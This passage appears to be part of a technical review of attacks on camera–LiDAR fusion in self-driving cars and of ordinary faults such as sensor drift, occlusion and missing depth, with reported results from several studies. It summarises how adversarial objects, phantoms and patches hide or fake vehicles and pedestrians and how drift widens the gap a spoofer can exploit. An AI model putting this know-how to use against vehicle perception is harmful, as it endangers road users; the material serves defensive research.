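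LiDAR detectors can also miss a person who is carrying something. *ObjVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated pedestrians holding combinations of items such as boxes and umbrellas, and tested six detectors that use only LiDAR. The detectors found 76% to 96% of ordinary pedestrians but only 10% to 38% of those with the extra objects. The paper reports that people carrying real objects also evaded the detectors. The LiDAR still returned points from something solid in the road, but the networks failed to label it as a pedestrian. A simple rule that stops the car for any large solid object could therefore help when the detector fails.

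### One object with a misleading shape and colour

An attacker who can place an object in the scene can alter the camera and LiDAR data at once. In 2021, working entirely in simulation, Abdelfattah and colleagues designed an object about the size of a large suitcase that was meant to hide a car from the detector when placed on its roof. They started from a grey sphere 80 cm across and adjusted its shape and colours over 3,712 recorded scenes. For each scene, they calculated where the LiDAR's beams would hit the object and rendered it into the photograph, so that the camera and LiDAR data agreed.

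The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each version hid, out of 3,769 test scenes.

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (feature fusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24% | 5% |
| Computed shape only | 34% | 6% |
| Computed colours only | 43% | 49% |
| Both | 56% | 63% |

On EPNet, the shape alone had almost no effect. The colours accounted for most of the attack's effect, although adding the shape to them gained another 15 points. Fusion seems to have made the detector less vulnerable to shape but more vulnerable to colour. An earlier shape-only attack hid cars from PointRCNN, a similar detector without a camera, 32% of the time. The two tests used different objects, so the comparison is rough.

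Part of the success on the cascaded model did not come from the attack. A plain sphere hid a quarter of the cars, probably because the network had rarely been trained on frustums that contained anything besides a car. Abdelfattah and colleagues also counted a car as hidden when no predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 0.7. Many of these cars may still have had a badly fitting box, which could be enough to make a driving system brake.

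*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also used one physical object against both sensors, but the object was itself the obstacle, shaped so that the car would fail to detect it. Such attacks cost more than a printed patch, and Cheng and colleagues mention industrial-grade 3D printers among the equipment. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe a 2024 successor that interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

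### A phantom in both streams

An attacker could spoof each sensor separately and make the two false signals agree, without building an object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose projecting an infrared pattern that the camera records as a person or car, and injecting LiDAR points at the same location. They simulated the outcome by pasting pictures and clusters of points into 400 recorded road scenes, 20 to 40 m ahead of the car. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), with an average confidence of 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

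The experiment does not show that the agreement between sensors mattered. The detector, PointPillars, was originally published as a network for LiDAR points alone. Khan and Hasan describe it as part of a fusion pipeline, but they did not repeat the test without the camera patch, so the fake points may account for the entire 85.5%. Since these points imitated real cars and pedestrians, a good detector would probably have detected them.

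Khan, Islam and Hasan, two of whom also wrote *Cross-Modal Phantom*, list physical obstacles to these attacks. Filters on car cameras block most infrared light, so an invisible laser needs far more power, but too much power saturates the picture. The fake camera and LiDAR signals must also arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. In 50 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph moves 67 cm, enough to separate a fake pedestrian's image from its LiDAR points.

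### Which attacks reach the brakes

A detector's mistake matters only if it changes what the car does. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and traced each kind of attack from the sensor through tracking, prediction and planning to a physical effect. Fifteen outside researchers each checked the analysis of one paper that they had written or knew well. They mostly found it correct, but their checks covered only 13 of the 38 categories of attack. An attack generally has to meet several conditions to get that far:

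- *It must get through fusion.* The corrupted sensor has to outweigh the others, or the attacker has to corrupt them too.
- *It must last.* Tracking software bridges an occasional missed detection, so hiding an object requires errors in nearly every frame.
- *It must happen close to the car's path.* A phantom far away doesn't trigger hard braking by itself.
- *The situation must suit it.* Misreading a sign or mispredicting another driver causes a crash only in particular scenes.

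These conditions favour objects that hide from both sensors, at least if they work continuously, and LiDAR attacks on cars that give LiDAR the most weight. Cheng and colleagues believe that this weighting explains why LiDAR-only attacks have succeeded against Baidu's Apollo, which uses late fusion. Zhang and colleagues see a way round the difficulty of spoofing at close range. The attacker creates a fake moving vehicle at medium distance, and the car's software predicts that it will hit the car.

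They classify patches that hide objects from a camera as dangerous only to cars that rely on cameras. That seems to understate the risk to detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR features, since Park, Cheng and their colleagues show that attacking the camera alone can fool them. Their results are mostly detection scores for separate frames, though, and a patch would have to keep working as a moving car's distance and angle to it changed.

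Ordinary engineering choices can also block an attack. One published attack placed objects near a parked car so that the victim would predict it was about to move. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the attack would work on Apollo, which doesn't make this prediction for stationary vehicles.

Other attacks need less precision than hiding an object. When Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data, the tracker dropped the car and lost its history. When they delayed the LiDAR stream by one second, BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. Earlier work had delayed a sensor's processing by more than 8 seconds in some cases. Zhang and colleagues inserted both errors by hand, so their tests show the effects of a successful attack, not how to carry one out.

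The evidence is limited overall. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined had been tested with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that 7 of 48 studies attacked fused systems and 15 included any real-world test. None of the experiments described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, used a fusion network newer than 2022. Later networks may weight their sensors differently, but these experiments do not show that they resist attacks better.

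### Training the fused detector to resist

Park and colleagues retrained AVOD in several ways and repeated their image-only attacks on vehicles. MaxSSN is a training method that corrupts one sensor at a time and minimises the largest resulting error. LEL is a fusion layer meant to limit the effect of a single noisy source.

| Training | Real vehicles hidden | False vehicles created |
|---|---|---|
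| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| Images with added fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN with LEL | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Preparing for bad weather gave almost no protection. The methods designed for a single corrupted source did better, especially against false vehicles, but they still let an attacker hide four vehicles in five. Adversarial training protected best against hiding. MaxSSN, with or without LEL, and adversarial training all reduced accuracy on unaltered data, but the researchers do not report by how much. The tests cover one old detector and faint changes to the whole image, so they give little evidence of how well a modern network would resist a strong local patch.

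### Checking the streams against each other

Comparing the outputs of separate camera and LiDAR detectors would probably catch the patches of Cheng and colleagues, because the LiDAR detector would still detect the car that the camera detector missed. The comparison would not catch an object that both detectors miss, a phantom that appears in both streams, or a frustum attack within the permitted range. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that papers often recommend fusion as the remedy for a single-sensor attack without testing it. Neither survey reports a measured detection or false-alarm rate for a camera–LiDAR comparison.

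Cheng and colleagues point out that after an alarm, a car must still work out which sensor to trust. If it suspects a camera attack, it could switch to a second network that uses only LiDAR. In normal conditions, that would have lowered the Peking University model's mAP by 0.03 and the MIT model's by 0.09 on nuScenes. But switching to LiDAR would be the wrong response to a mirror or a laser spoofer, so the car would need other evidence about which sensor's data is false. Checks on a single sensor's data can supply some of that evidence. Software can test whether LiDAR points are consistent with occlusion, since a solid object should block beams from reaching anything behind it, or whether a detected object moves smoothly from frame to frame.

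## Occlusion, rotation and sensor misalignment without an attacker

Comparing sensors works as a defence only if they agree when nobody is interfering with them, and on real vehicles and robots they often don't. Mounts bend, cameras tilt, parked cars block the view of people, and shiny surfaces return no depth. These conditions lower accuracy and also cause disagreements that a designer might want to treat as a sign of spoofing.

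### What half a degree does to a measured distance

Calibration records where each sensor sits and which way it points. The stereo formula from the first section assumes that both cameras point in exactly the same direction. If one of them turns sideways by 0.5° after calibration, everything near the centre of its image shifts by

f × tan(0.5°) = 1000 × 0.0087 = 8.7 pixels

for a focal length of 1000 pixels. The software can't separate this shift from real disparity, so every disparity comes out 8.7 pixels too large or too small, depending on which way the camera turned. For cameras 12 cm apart:

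| True distance | True disparity | Measured, 8.7 pixels too large | Measured, 8.7 pixels too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 240 pixels | 0.48 m | 0.52 m |
| 2 m | 60 pixels | 1.75 m | 2.3 m |
| 10 m | 12 pixels | 5.8 m | 37 m |
| 20 m | 6 pixels | 8.1 m | None, because the disparity is negative |

Turning the camera affects the differences in disparity between neighbouring points much less than it affects measured distances. In the earlier example of a face half a metre away, the nose and the ears differ by 40 pixels of disparity both before and after the camera turns. The turn would hardly affect a check for flatness at arm's length, but it would make a check on whether a pedestrian is 10 m or 37 m away useless.

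If one camera tilts up or down instead, each point lands 8.7 pixels above or below the row the software searches, so the software may find no match or a wrong one.

The same half-degree misalignment between a camera and a LiDAR moves a point sideways by 26 cm at 30 m. For a pedestrian 50 cm wide, about half of the LiDAR points then land on background pixels when software projects them into the picture. The shift also affects late fusion, which compares boxes from the two sensors. Two perfect boxes around that pedestrian, one shifted by 26 cm, have an overlap of (50 − 26) / (50 + 26), or about 0.3. A common matching threshold is 0.5, so the two sensors would appear to have detected different objects. A car 1.8 m wide at the same distance would have an overlap of 0.75.

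### How far sensors drift in use

*RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports rare measurements from a whole fleet of devices, hats with six cameras that record people working with their hands to provide training data for robots. The makers calibrate each hat at the factory, but in use the angle between cameras had shifted by 0.2° to 1.1°, with a median of about 0.5°. Matching points lay 1 to 5 pixels off the line where the software expected them, and depth at arm's length was wrong by 1 to 2 cm. A purely sideways turn of 0.5° would cause a depth error of about 4 cm with these cameras, so much of the drift was probably in other directions.

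The researchers attribute the misalignment to mechanical stress and temperature. They also cite Meta's Aria research glasses, where taking the glasses off was enough to change the angle between the stereo cameras by about 0.4°. These figures don't apply directly to cars, which hold their sensors more rigidly than a hat or glasses do. But a car also has to measure objects tens of metres away, where a smaller change in angle causes as much error.

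A camera and a LiDAR can also agree and both be wrong. If the mount they share twists by 2°, a car 100 m ahead appears 3.5 m to one side in the data from both, about the width of a lane, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, tested four detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data. They misaligned the two sensors by up to several degrees, either by turning the LiDAR or by turning the camera the opposite way. Both rotations produced the same misalignment, but accuracy fell sharply only when the LiDAR had moved. This makes sense because these detectors take an object's position mainly from LiDAR.

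### Which faults hurt fused detectors most

Researchers test fused detectors against ordinary faults by damaging recorded driving data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, applied 16 kinds of damage, each at three strengths, to the nuScenes driving data and ran six camera–LiDAR detectors on the results. For each detector they computed

resilience = average accuracy on damaged data / accuracy on clean data.

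Accuracy here is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and heading. Averaged over all the faults, the detectors kept between 55% (BEVFusion) and 67% (CMT) of their clean accuracy. Is-Fusion, the most accurate detector on clean data, kept 62%, so high clean accuracy did not reliably predict resilience.

Results were worst under the benchmark's "cross sensor" fault, which removes 8, 16 or 20 of the LiDAR's 32 beams to imitate a different model of sensor. This fault did the most harm when cameras failed at the same time, though losing two, four or five of the six cameras had little effect by itself. Fog and badly synchronised sensors did moderate harm at the two milder strengths and much more at the most severe.

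*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for similar faults. The table shows mAP in percent for BEVFusion and for the paper's own network, described below. Both were trained only on clean data.

| Fault | BEVFusion | Ding and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| One of six cameras lost | 64.1 | 65.3 |
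| Half of the LiDAR beams lost | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| LiDAR covers 240° instead of 360° | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| LiDAR covers 180° | 31.0 | 36.9 |
| LiDAR covers 90° | 16.4 | 24.6 |
| One LiDAR beam left | 11.3 | 22.8 |

Losing half of the LiDAR beams reduced BEVFusion's mAP over two and a half times as much as losing a camera. BEVFusion kept 45% of its mAP when the LiDAR covered half of the circle around the vehicle, and 24% when it covered a quarter. The cameras still covered the full circle, so the network apparently detected almost nothing where it had only camera data.

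Good results under ordinary faults, such as a camera failure, are weak evidence that a network can resist spoofing. Cheng and colleagues' road patch did far more damage to two BEVFusion models than a camera failure, without touching the LiDAR. This is because the patch supplies false information that an attacker chose for its effect, rather than just removing information as a failed camera does.

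*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) also reported substantial harm from misalignment, using MultiCorrupt, another corrupted version of nuScenes. BEVFusion's NDS fell from 0.70 on clean data to 0.58, 0.49 and 0.42 at three increasing levels of misalignment between the sensors. Delays between the sensors lowered it to 0.63, 0.54 and 0.47.

Some designs tolerate misalignment much better than others. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two of their own detectors, RoboFusion and its successor RoboDistill. They tested both on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which are damaged versions of two road datasets. Both detectors scored about 88% average precision for cars on clean KITTI data. With misaligned sensors, RoboFusion fell to 55% and RoboDistill to 75%. On nuScenes-C, RoboDistill lost only about 2 points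 of mean average precision. But the researchers had prepared RoboDistill's image network on the same families of damage that the benchmark contains, so its good scores may not carry over to unanticipated faults.

These benchmarks probably overstate the effect of slow drift. The mildest misalignment in *MSC-Bench* is 1°, close to the largest drift in the fleet of hats, although it affects only a fifth of the data. The stronger levels, 2° and 3°, are more like the misalignment caused by someone knocking a sensor.

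### Partly hidden objects

When a post or a parked car hides part of a pedestrian, the colour and texture of the visible part stay correct. The outline becomes less reliable because some of it now belongs to the object in front. That object also blocks some LiDAR beams, so fewer points land on the person.

Stereo also loses a strip beside the obstruction where only one camera can see the background. The strip is as wide as the difference in disparity between the obstruction and the object behind it. For the modest stereo pair, a post at 5 m has a disparity of 24 pixels and a person at 10 m has 12. A person 50 cm wide spans 50 pixels at that distance, and 12 of them have no true match.

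A monocular depth network tends to blur distances across the edge between two objects. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) use these errors to judge whether a detected pedestrian is partly hidden, without trying to recover the hidden parts. They had first tried to make a pedestrian detector cope with occlusion by giving it estimated depth, masking parts of people during training, and adding attention layers. None of these improved detection outside the training data in the set-ups they tried, and adding depth lowered accuracy.

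Their method compares two distance estimates from one camera. The first uses apparent height. A person of height S whose box is h pixels tall should be at distance fS/h. Hiding the legs barely changes this estimate, because the detector has learned from boxes that cover the whole person, hidden parts included. The second is the smallest depth that a monocular network reports inside the box. If a car hides the legs, that value belongs to the car and is too small. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives

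(d × h) × a constant,

where d is the smallest depth. The constant contains the focal length, the assumed height of a person and the depth network's scale. Nobody needs to know it to put people in order, so the method ranks them by d × h alone, and the lowest values suggest occlusion.

Two pedestrians from one KITTI photograph show why the order is safer to rely on than the size of the disagreement. The last column gives the calculated result if the depth network overestimated distances by 25%.

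| Pedestrian | Distance from height | Distance from depth | Disagreement | Disagreement if depth reads 25% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 10.5 m | 10.7 m | 2% | 27% |
| Partly hidden | 20.8 m | 13.6 m | 34% | 18% |

With the wrong scale, the visible pedestrian has the larger disagreement. But multiplying every d by 1.25 doesn't change which pedestrian has the smaller d × h, so the ranking still puts the hidden pedestrian first. On the KITTI test set, the ranking separated heavily hidden pedestrians from visible ones with an AUC of 0.909. The absolute difference had an AUC of 0.872 with the correct scale and 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, with the scale 25% too high.

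Ranking doesn't protect against every depth error. If the network adds 2 m to every distance, the estimates for nearby people increase by a larger proportion than those for distant people, so the score depends partly on distance. This error lowered the AUC in the worst distance band from 0.894 to 0.839. A developer can detect it without occlusion labels, because the scores of fully visible people start to vary with distance.

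The AUC for people who were slightly hidden was 0.775. The main test also excluded anyone the detector had missed, including 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians. With hand-drawn boxes for everyone, the AUC for heavy occlusion was 0.888.

A half-size picture of a person on a nearby wall would produce the same disagreement between height and depth as a half-hidden pedestrian. The picture's height suggests a person far away, while the estimated depth is small if the network gets the wall right. A spoofing alarm based on this score would therefore also go off whenever someone stepped out from behind a parked car.

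### Where depth readings are missing

Depth sensors leave holes in their maps where too little of their light returns or it returns from the wrong place. *Object Recognition Robust to Imperfect Depth Data*, an early study by Fouhey, Collet and colleagues with Microsoft's Kinect camera, lists reflective surfaces, steep viewing angles, poor lighting and objects too close to the sensor as causes. In 200 scenes of objects on tables, the camera measured depth for only 35% of the image on average.

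Many programs fill the holes by copying or smoothing nearby readings. This works for small gaps, but in large ones the program invents a surface. When the researchers' recogniser trusted filled-in depth as much as measured depth, its recall could fall 15% below that of a recogniser using the image alone. They fixed this by giving each depth value a weight

c = 1 / (1 + γ²), with γ² = ψ² + (distance to the nearest real reading)² / b².

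The result is c × (depth evidence) + (1 − c) × (image evidence), where c is the weight given to depth. ψ sets the weight of a real reading, and b sets how quickly, in pixels, the weight falls with distance from one. With ψ = 1, a real reading has a weight of 0.5, a filled-in value b pixels away has 0.33, and one 3b pixels away has 0.09. The recogniser therefore relies more on the image as the holes in the depth data get larger. This is the right response to gaps that no attacker caused, but it also means depth does little to counter a patch on a shiny or unmeasurable object.

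Dark paint causes similar gaps in LiDAR data because it returns little of the laser's light. Driving benchmarks imitate incomplete returns by deleting LiDAR readings, which by itself lowers detection accuracy only slightly. In Ding and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5% to 67.0% at the highest severity. Liu and colleagues found that the same fault lowered accuracy substantially when cameras failed at the same time.

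### Tilted cameras and turned objects

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, generated 3D scenes with a program so they could change one thing at a time and still know the true depth. They made 13,693 variations of 38 scenes, each containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and tested nine monocular depth networks on them. The table shows the average relative depth error on the object in each scene.

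| Change to the scene | Average of nine networks | DepthPro, the most accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| Object turned | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Object moved | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Camera zoomed while moving, so the object stays the same size | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| Bars hide 10–40% of the object | 1.97 | 1.54 |
| Camera rolled about its viewing direction | 2.06 | 1.70 |

Rolling the camera gave the largest average error, 18% higher than turning the object, and 47% higher for DepthPro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because turning an object changes its true depth and the researchers kept such changes small. A roll only rotates the picture, so they could use larger angles.

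A plausible reason for the difference is that networks can use an object's height in the image as a distance cue. In the earlier example, the feet of a person 20 m away were 70 pixels below the horizon. If the camera rolls by 10° and the person is 300 pixels to one side of the centre, the feet move to 121 or 17 pixels below the centre line, depending on the direction of the roll. A network that used this cue without correcting for the roll would estimate a distance of 12 m in the first case and more than 80 m in the second. Turning a chair leaves its feet in about the same place, so the cue still works.

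Measured distances stay the same when a stereo pair or a LiDAR rolls as one unit, but the depth map turns, so a recogniser that uses it may still have trouble. For example, the fused colour-and-depth classifier that Zheng and colleagues attacked receives depth as a picture of surface directions relative to the camera, and those directions change when the camera rolls or a mug is turned on its side.

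There is little evidence on recognising objects in unusual poses from depth. The closest results are from Song and colleagues, who tested detectors on data in which the objects had been rotated. RoboDistill's average precision for cars fell from 88% to 81% on KITTI-C. On nuScenes-C, its mAP with camera and LiDAR fell from 70.5% to 66.9%. A LiDAR-only version lost less, falling from 65.1% to 64.2%, but was still less accurate. The objects are mostly vehicles, which nearly always stand on their wheels, so the results don't show how well a robot would recognise a mug on its side or an upside-down chair.

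### Correcting drift without a calibration target

A device can recalibrate itself by finding the same points in two cameras' pictures and adjusting the assumed angle between the cameras until the points line up. The hats do this once per recording session, without a calibration target or an operator. Ali and colleagues correct only rotation, because it accounts for most of the drift. They accept a correction only if it also improves the fit on points they had set aside and stays within about 1° of the factory value. The correction removed almost all of the mismatch between matching points.

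The sideways rotation that ruins depth estimates is also the hardest to detect this way. For a point x pixels to the side of the image centre and y pixels above it, a small sideways turn of θ radians moves the point along its row by about θ(f + x²/f) and off its row by only θxy/f. Movement along the row looks like ordinary disparity, so only movement off the row reveals the error. With θ = 0.5° and f = 1000 pixels, the point moves off its row by 0.2 pixels at (200, 100) and 3.1 pixels at (800, 450). Wide-angle lenses like those on the hats help because they supply points far from the centre.

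Aligning a camera with a LiDAR is harder because the two record different things. A common method takes LiDAR points where the distance jumps, such as at the side of a parked car, projects them into the camera image, and looks for the angle that puts them on visible edges. Ma and Yan (2026) tested this in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* on 27 recorded drives after adding known errors.

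| Added error | Average rotation error before correction | After correction from one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (0.5–2°, 2–10 cm) | 1.25° | 6.24° |
| Severe (5–10°, 20–35 cm) | 7.52° | 7.34° |

The correction made mild drift five times worse. Leaves, shadows and road markings produce many edges unrelated to distance, and in 93% of the mild cases the researchers examined, the software found a wrong angle that fitted the edges better than the true one. The software moved away from the true alignment even when the researchers added no error.

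Combining 20 frames reduced the severe rotation error by 2.5° but increased the position error by 18 cm. The researchers then tried a cautious gate, which accepts a correction only if repeated attempts agree with each other and with earlier results. The gate accepted no corrections on 15 final drives, so the vehicle's estimated path was the same as without correction. Applying every correction made the estimated path less accurate. These results are evidence against only one classical recalibration method, but they cover the mild drift that a vehicle is most likely to have.

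### Alarms for misalignment

Detecting drift is easier than measuring it. In Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, the task is only to decide whether a camera and a LiDAR are still aligned:

1. Project the LiDAR points into the picture, which gives a sparse depth image.
2. Run one small network on the picture and another on the depth image. Training brings their features close together at each position when the sensors are aligned and pushes them apart when they are not.
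3. Freeze both networks and train a classifier on their combined features to answer "aligned" or "misaligned".

In training, errors of up to 0.3° and 2 cm counted as aligned, and errors of 0.5° to 5° or 4 to 10 cm counted as misaligned. On a separate KITTI drive, the misalignment detector was about 99% accurate, took 26.5 milliseconds per frame and raised no false alarms. It caught 98% of pure rotations between 0.5° and 1°. But the aligned examples in this test were off by at most 0.1°, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm at 0.3°, which training counted as aligned.

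This alarm doesn't identify which sensor moved. *FlowCalib* is meant to detect whether the LiDAR has turned, using only LiDAR data. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and walls should appear to move straight backwards, but if the LiDAR has turned, they also drift sideways. FlowCalib classified 81% of samples correctly. It detected 96% of purely sideways errors but only 25% of purely up-and-down ones, which shift the whole scene almost uniformly. It raised a false alarm on 26% of aligned samples. At two samples per second, that would be about one false alarm every two seconds, so a car would have to combine many samples before reacting. The experiments also used hand-made labels, which a car on the road doesn't have, to remove moving vehicles.

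### Detectors that can lose a sensor

An alarm is more useful if the detector can keep working without the suspect sensor. Ordinary fusion networks do this badly because they aren't trained with a sensor missing. Essl and colleagues trained BEVFusion's later layers on a mix of examples, some with both sensors, some with only LiDAR and some with only cameras. Their version averages the two sets of features when both are present and passes on the remaining set when one is missing. UniBEV is an earlier network that can also run on one sensor. The scores are mAP on nuScenes.

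| Available sensors | BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues' version | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.642 |
| LiDAR only | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

The new training did not reduce performance when both sensors worked, and it recovered most of the performance lost when the cameras failed. Losing the LiDAR still greatly reduced performance. The method hardly helped with misalignment, where the NDS was 0.59, 0.51 and 0.44, compared with 0.58, 0.49 and 0.42 for the original. A misaligned sensor still delivers data, so the network keeps averaging it in.

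Ding and colleagues try to make that decision inside the network. Their design separates the information the two sensors share from the information only one of them provides, then builds three versions of the features: one centred on the camera, one on LiDAR and one on both. A small network sets the weight of each version for each scene. Averaged over the sensor faults they tested, the design kept 64% of its mAP on clean data, compared with 56% for BEVFusion. But the small network computes its weights from features that an attacker can change, and the tests included no attack.

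### Why drift loosens a check, and what a spoofer gains

A consistency check has to accept the disagreements that drift causes, or it will raise false alarms constantly. For the pedestrian 50 cm wide at 30 m, a drift of 0.5° cuts the overlap between the camera's box and the LiDAR's box to 0.31. To still match the two boxes, the designer has to lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.3.

The lower threshold applies to false objects too. In the earlier frustum attack example, with a real car 18 m away, it lets a fake car pass anywhere between 9.9 and 32.9 m, instead of between 12.7 and 25.5 m. The attacker doesn't have to cause any drift, and gains most when the sensors are well aligned, because the whole tolerance is then available for the fake.

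Drift weakens a check on absolute stereo distance even more. If the check has to tolerate 8.7 pixels of drift, it can't distinguish surfaces beyond about 14 m (120/8.7 ≈ 13.8) from the horizon. The painted wall at 40 m, with its disparity of 3 pixels, would pass as open road.

Designers can recover some of this loss by comparing measurements that drift affects equally. A small turn of the camera preserves the difference in disparity between a person and the wall behind them, the relief of a face, and the order of scores in the occlusion method. These comparisons need a nearby reference, which an object alone on an empty road may not have.

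The other way is to limit the drift. At 1.1°, the largest drift in the fleet of hats, the LiDAR's box round the pedestrian at 30 m would be 58 cm from the camera's, and the two would not overlap. If a misalignment alarm reliably kept the error within 0.3°, the shift would be 16 cm and the overlap 0.52, just above the original threshold of 0.5. This assumes perfect boxes, and real ones have errors.
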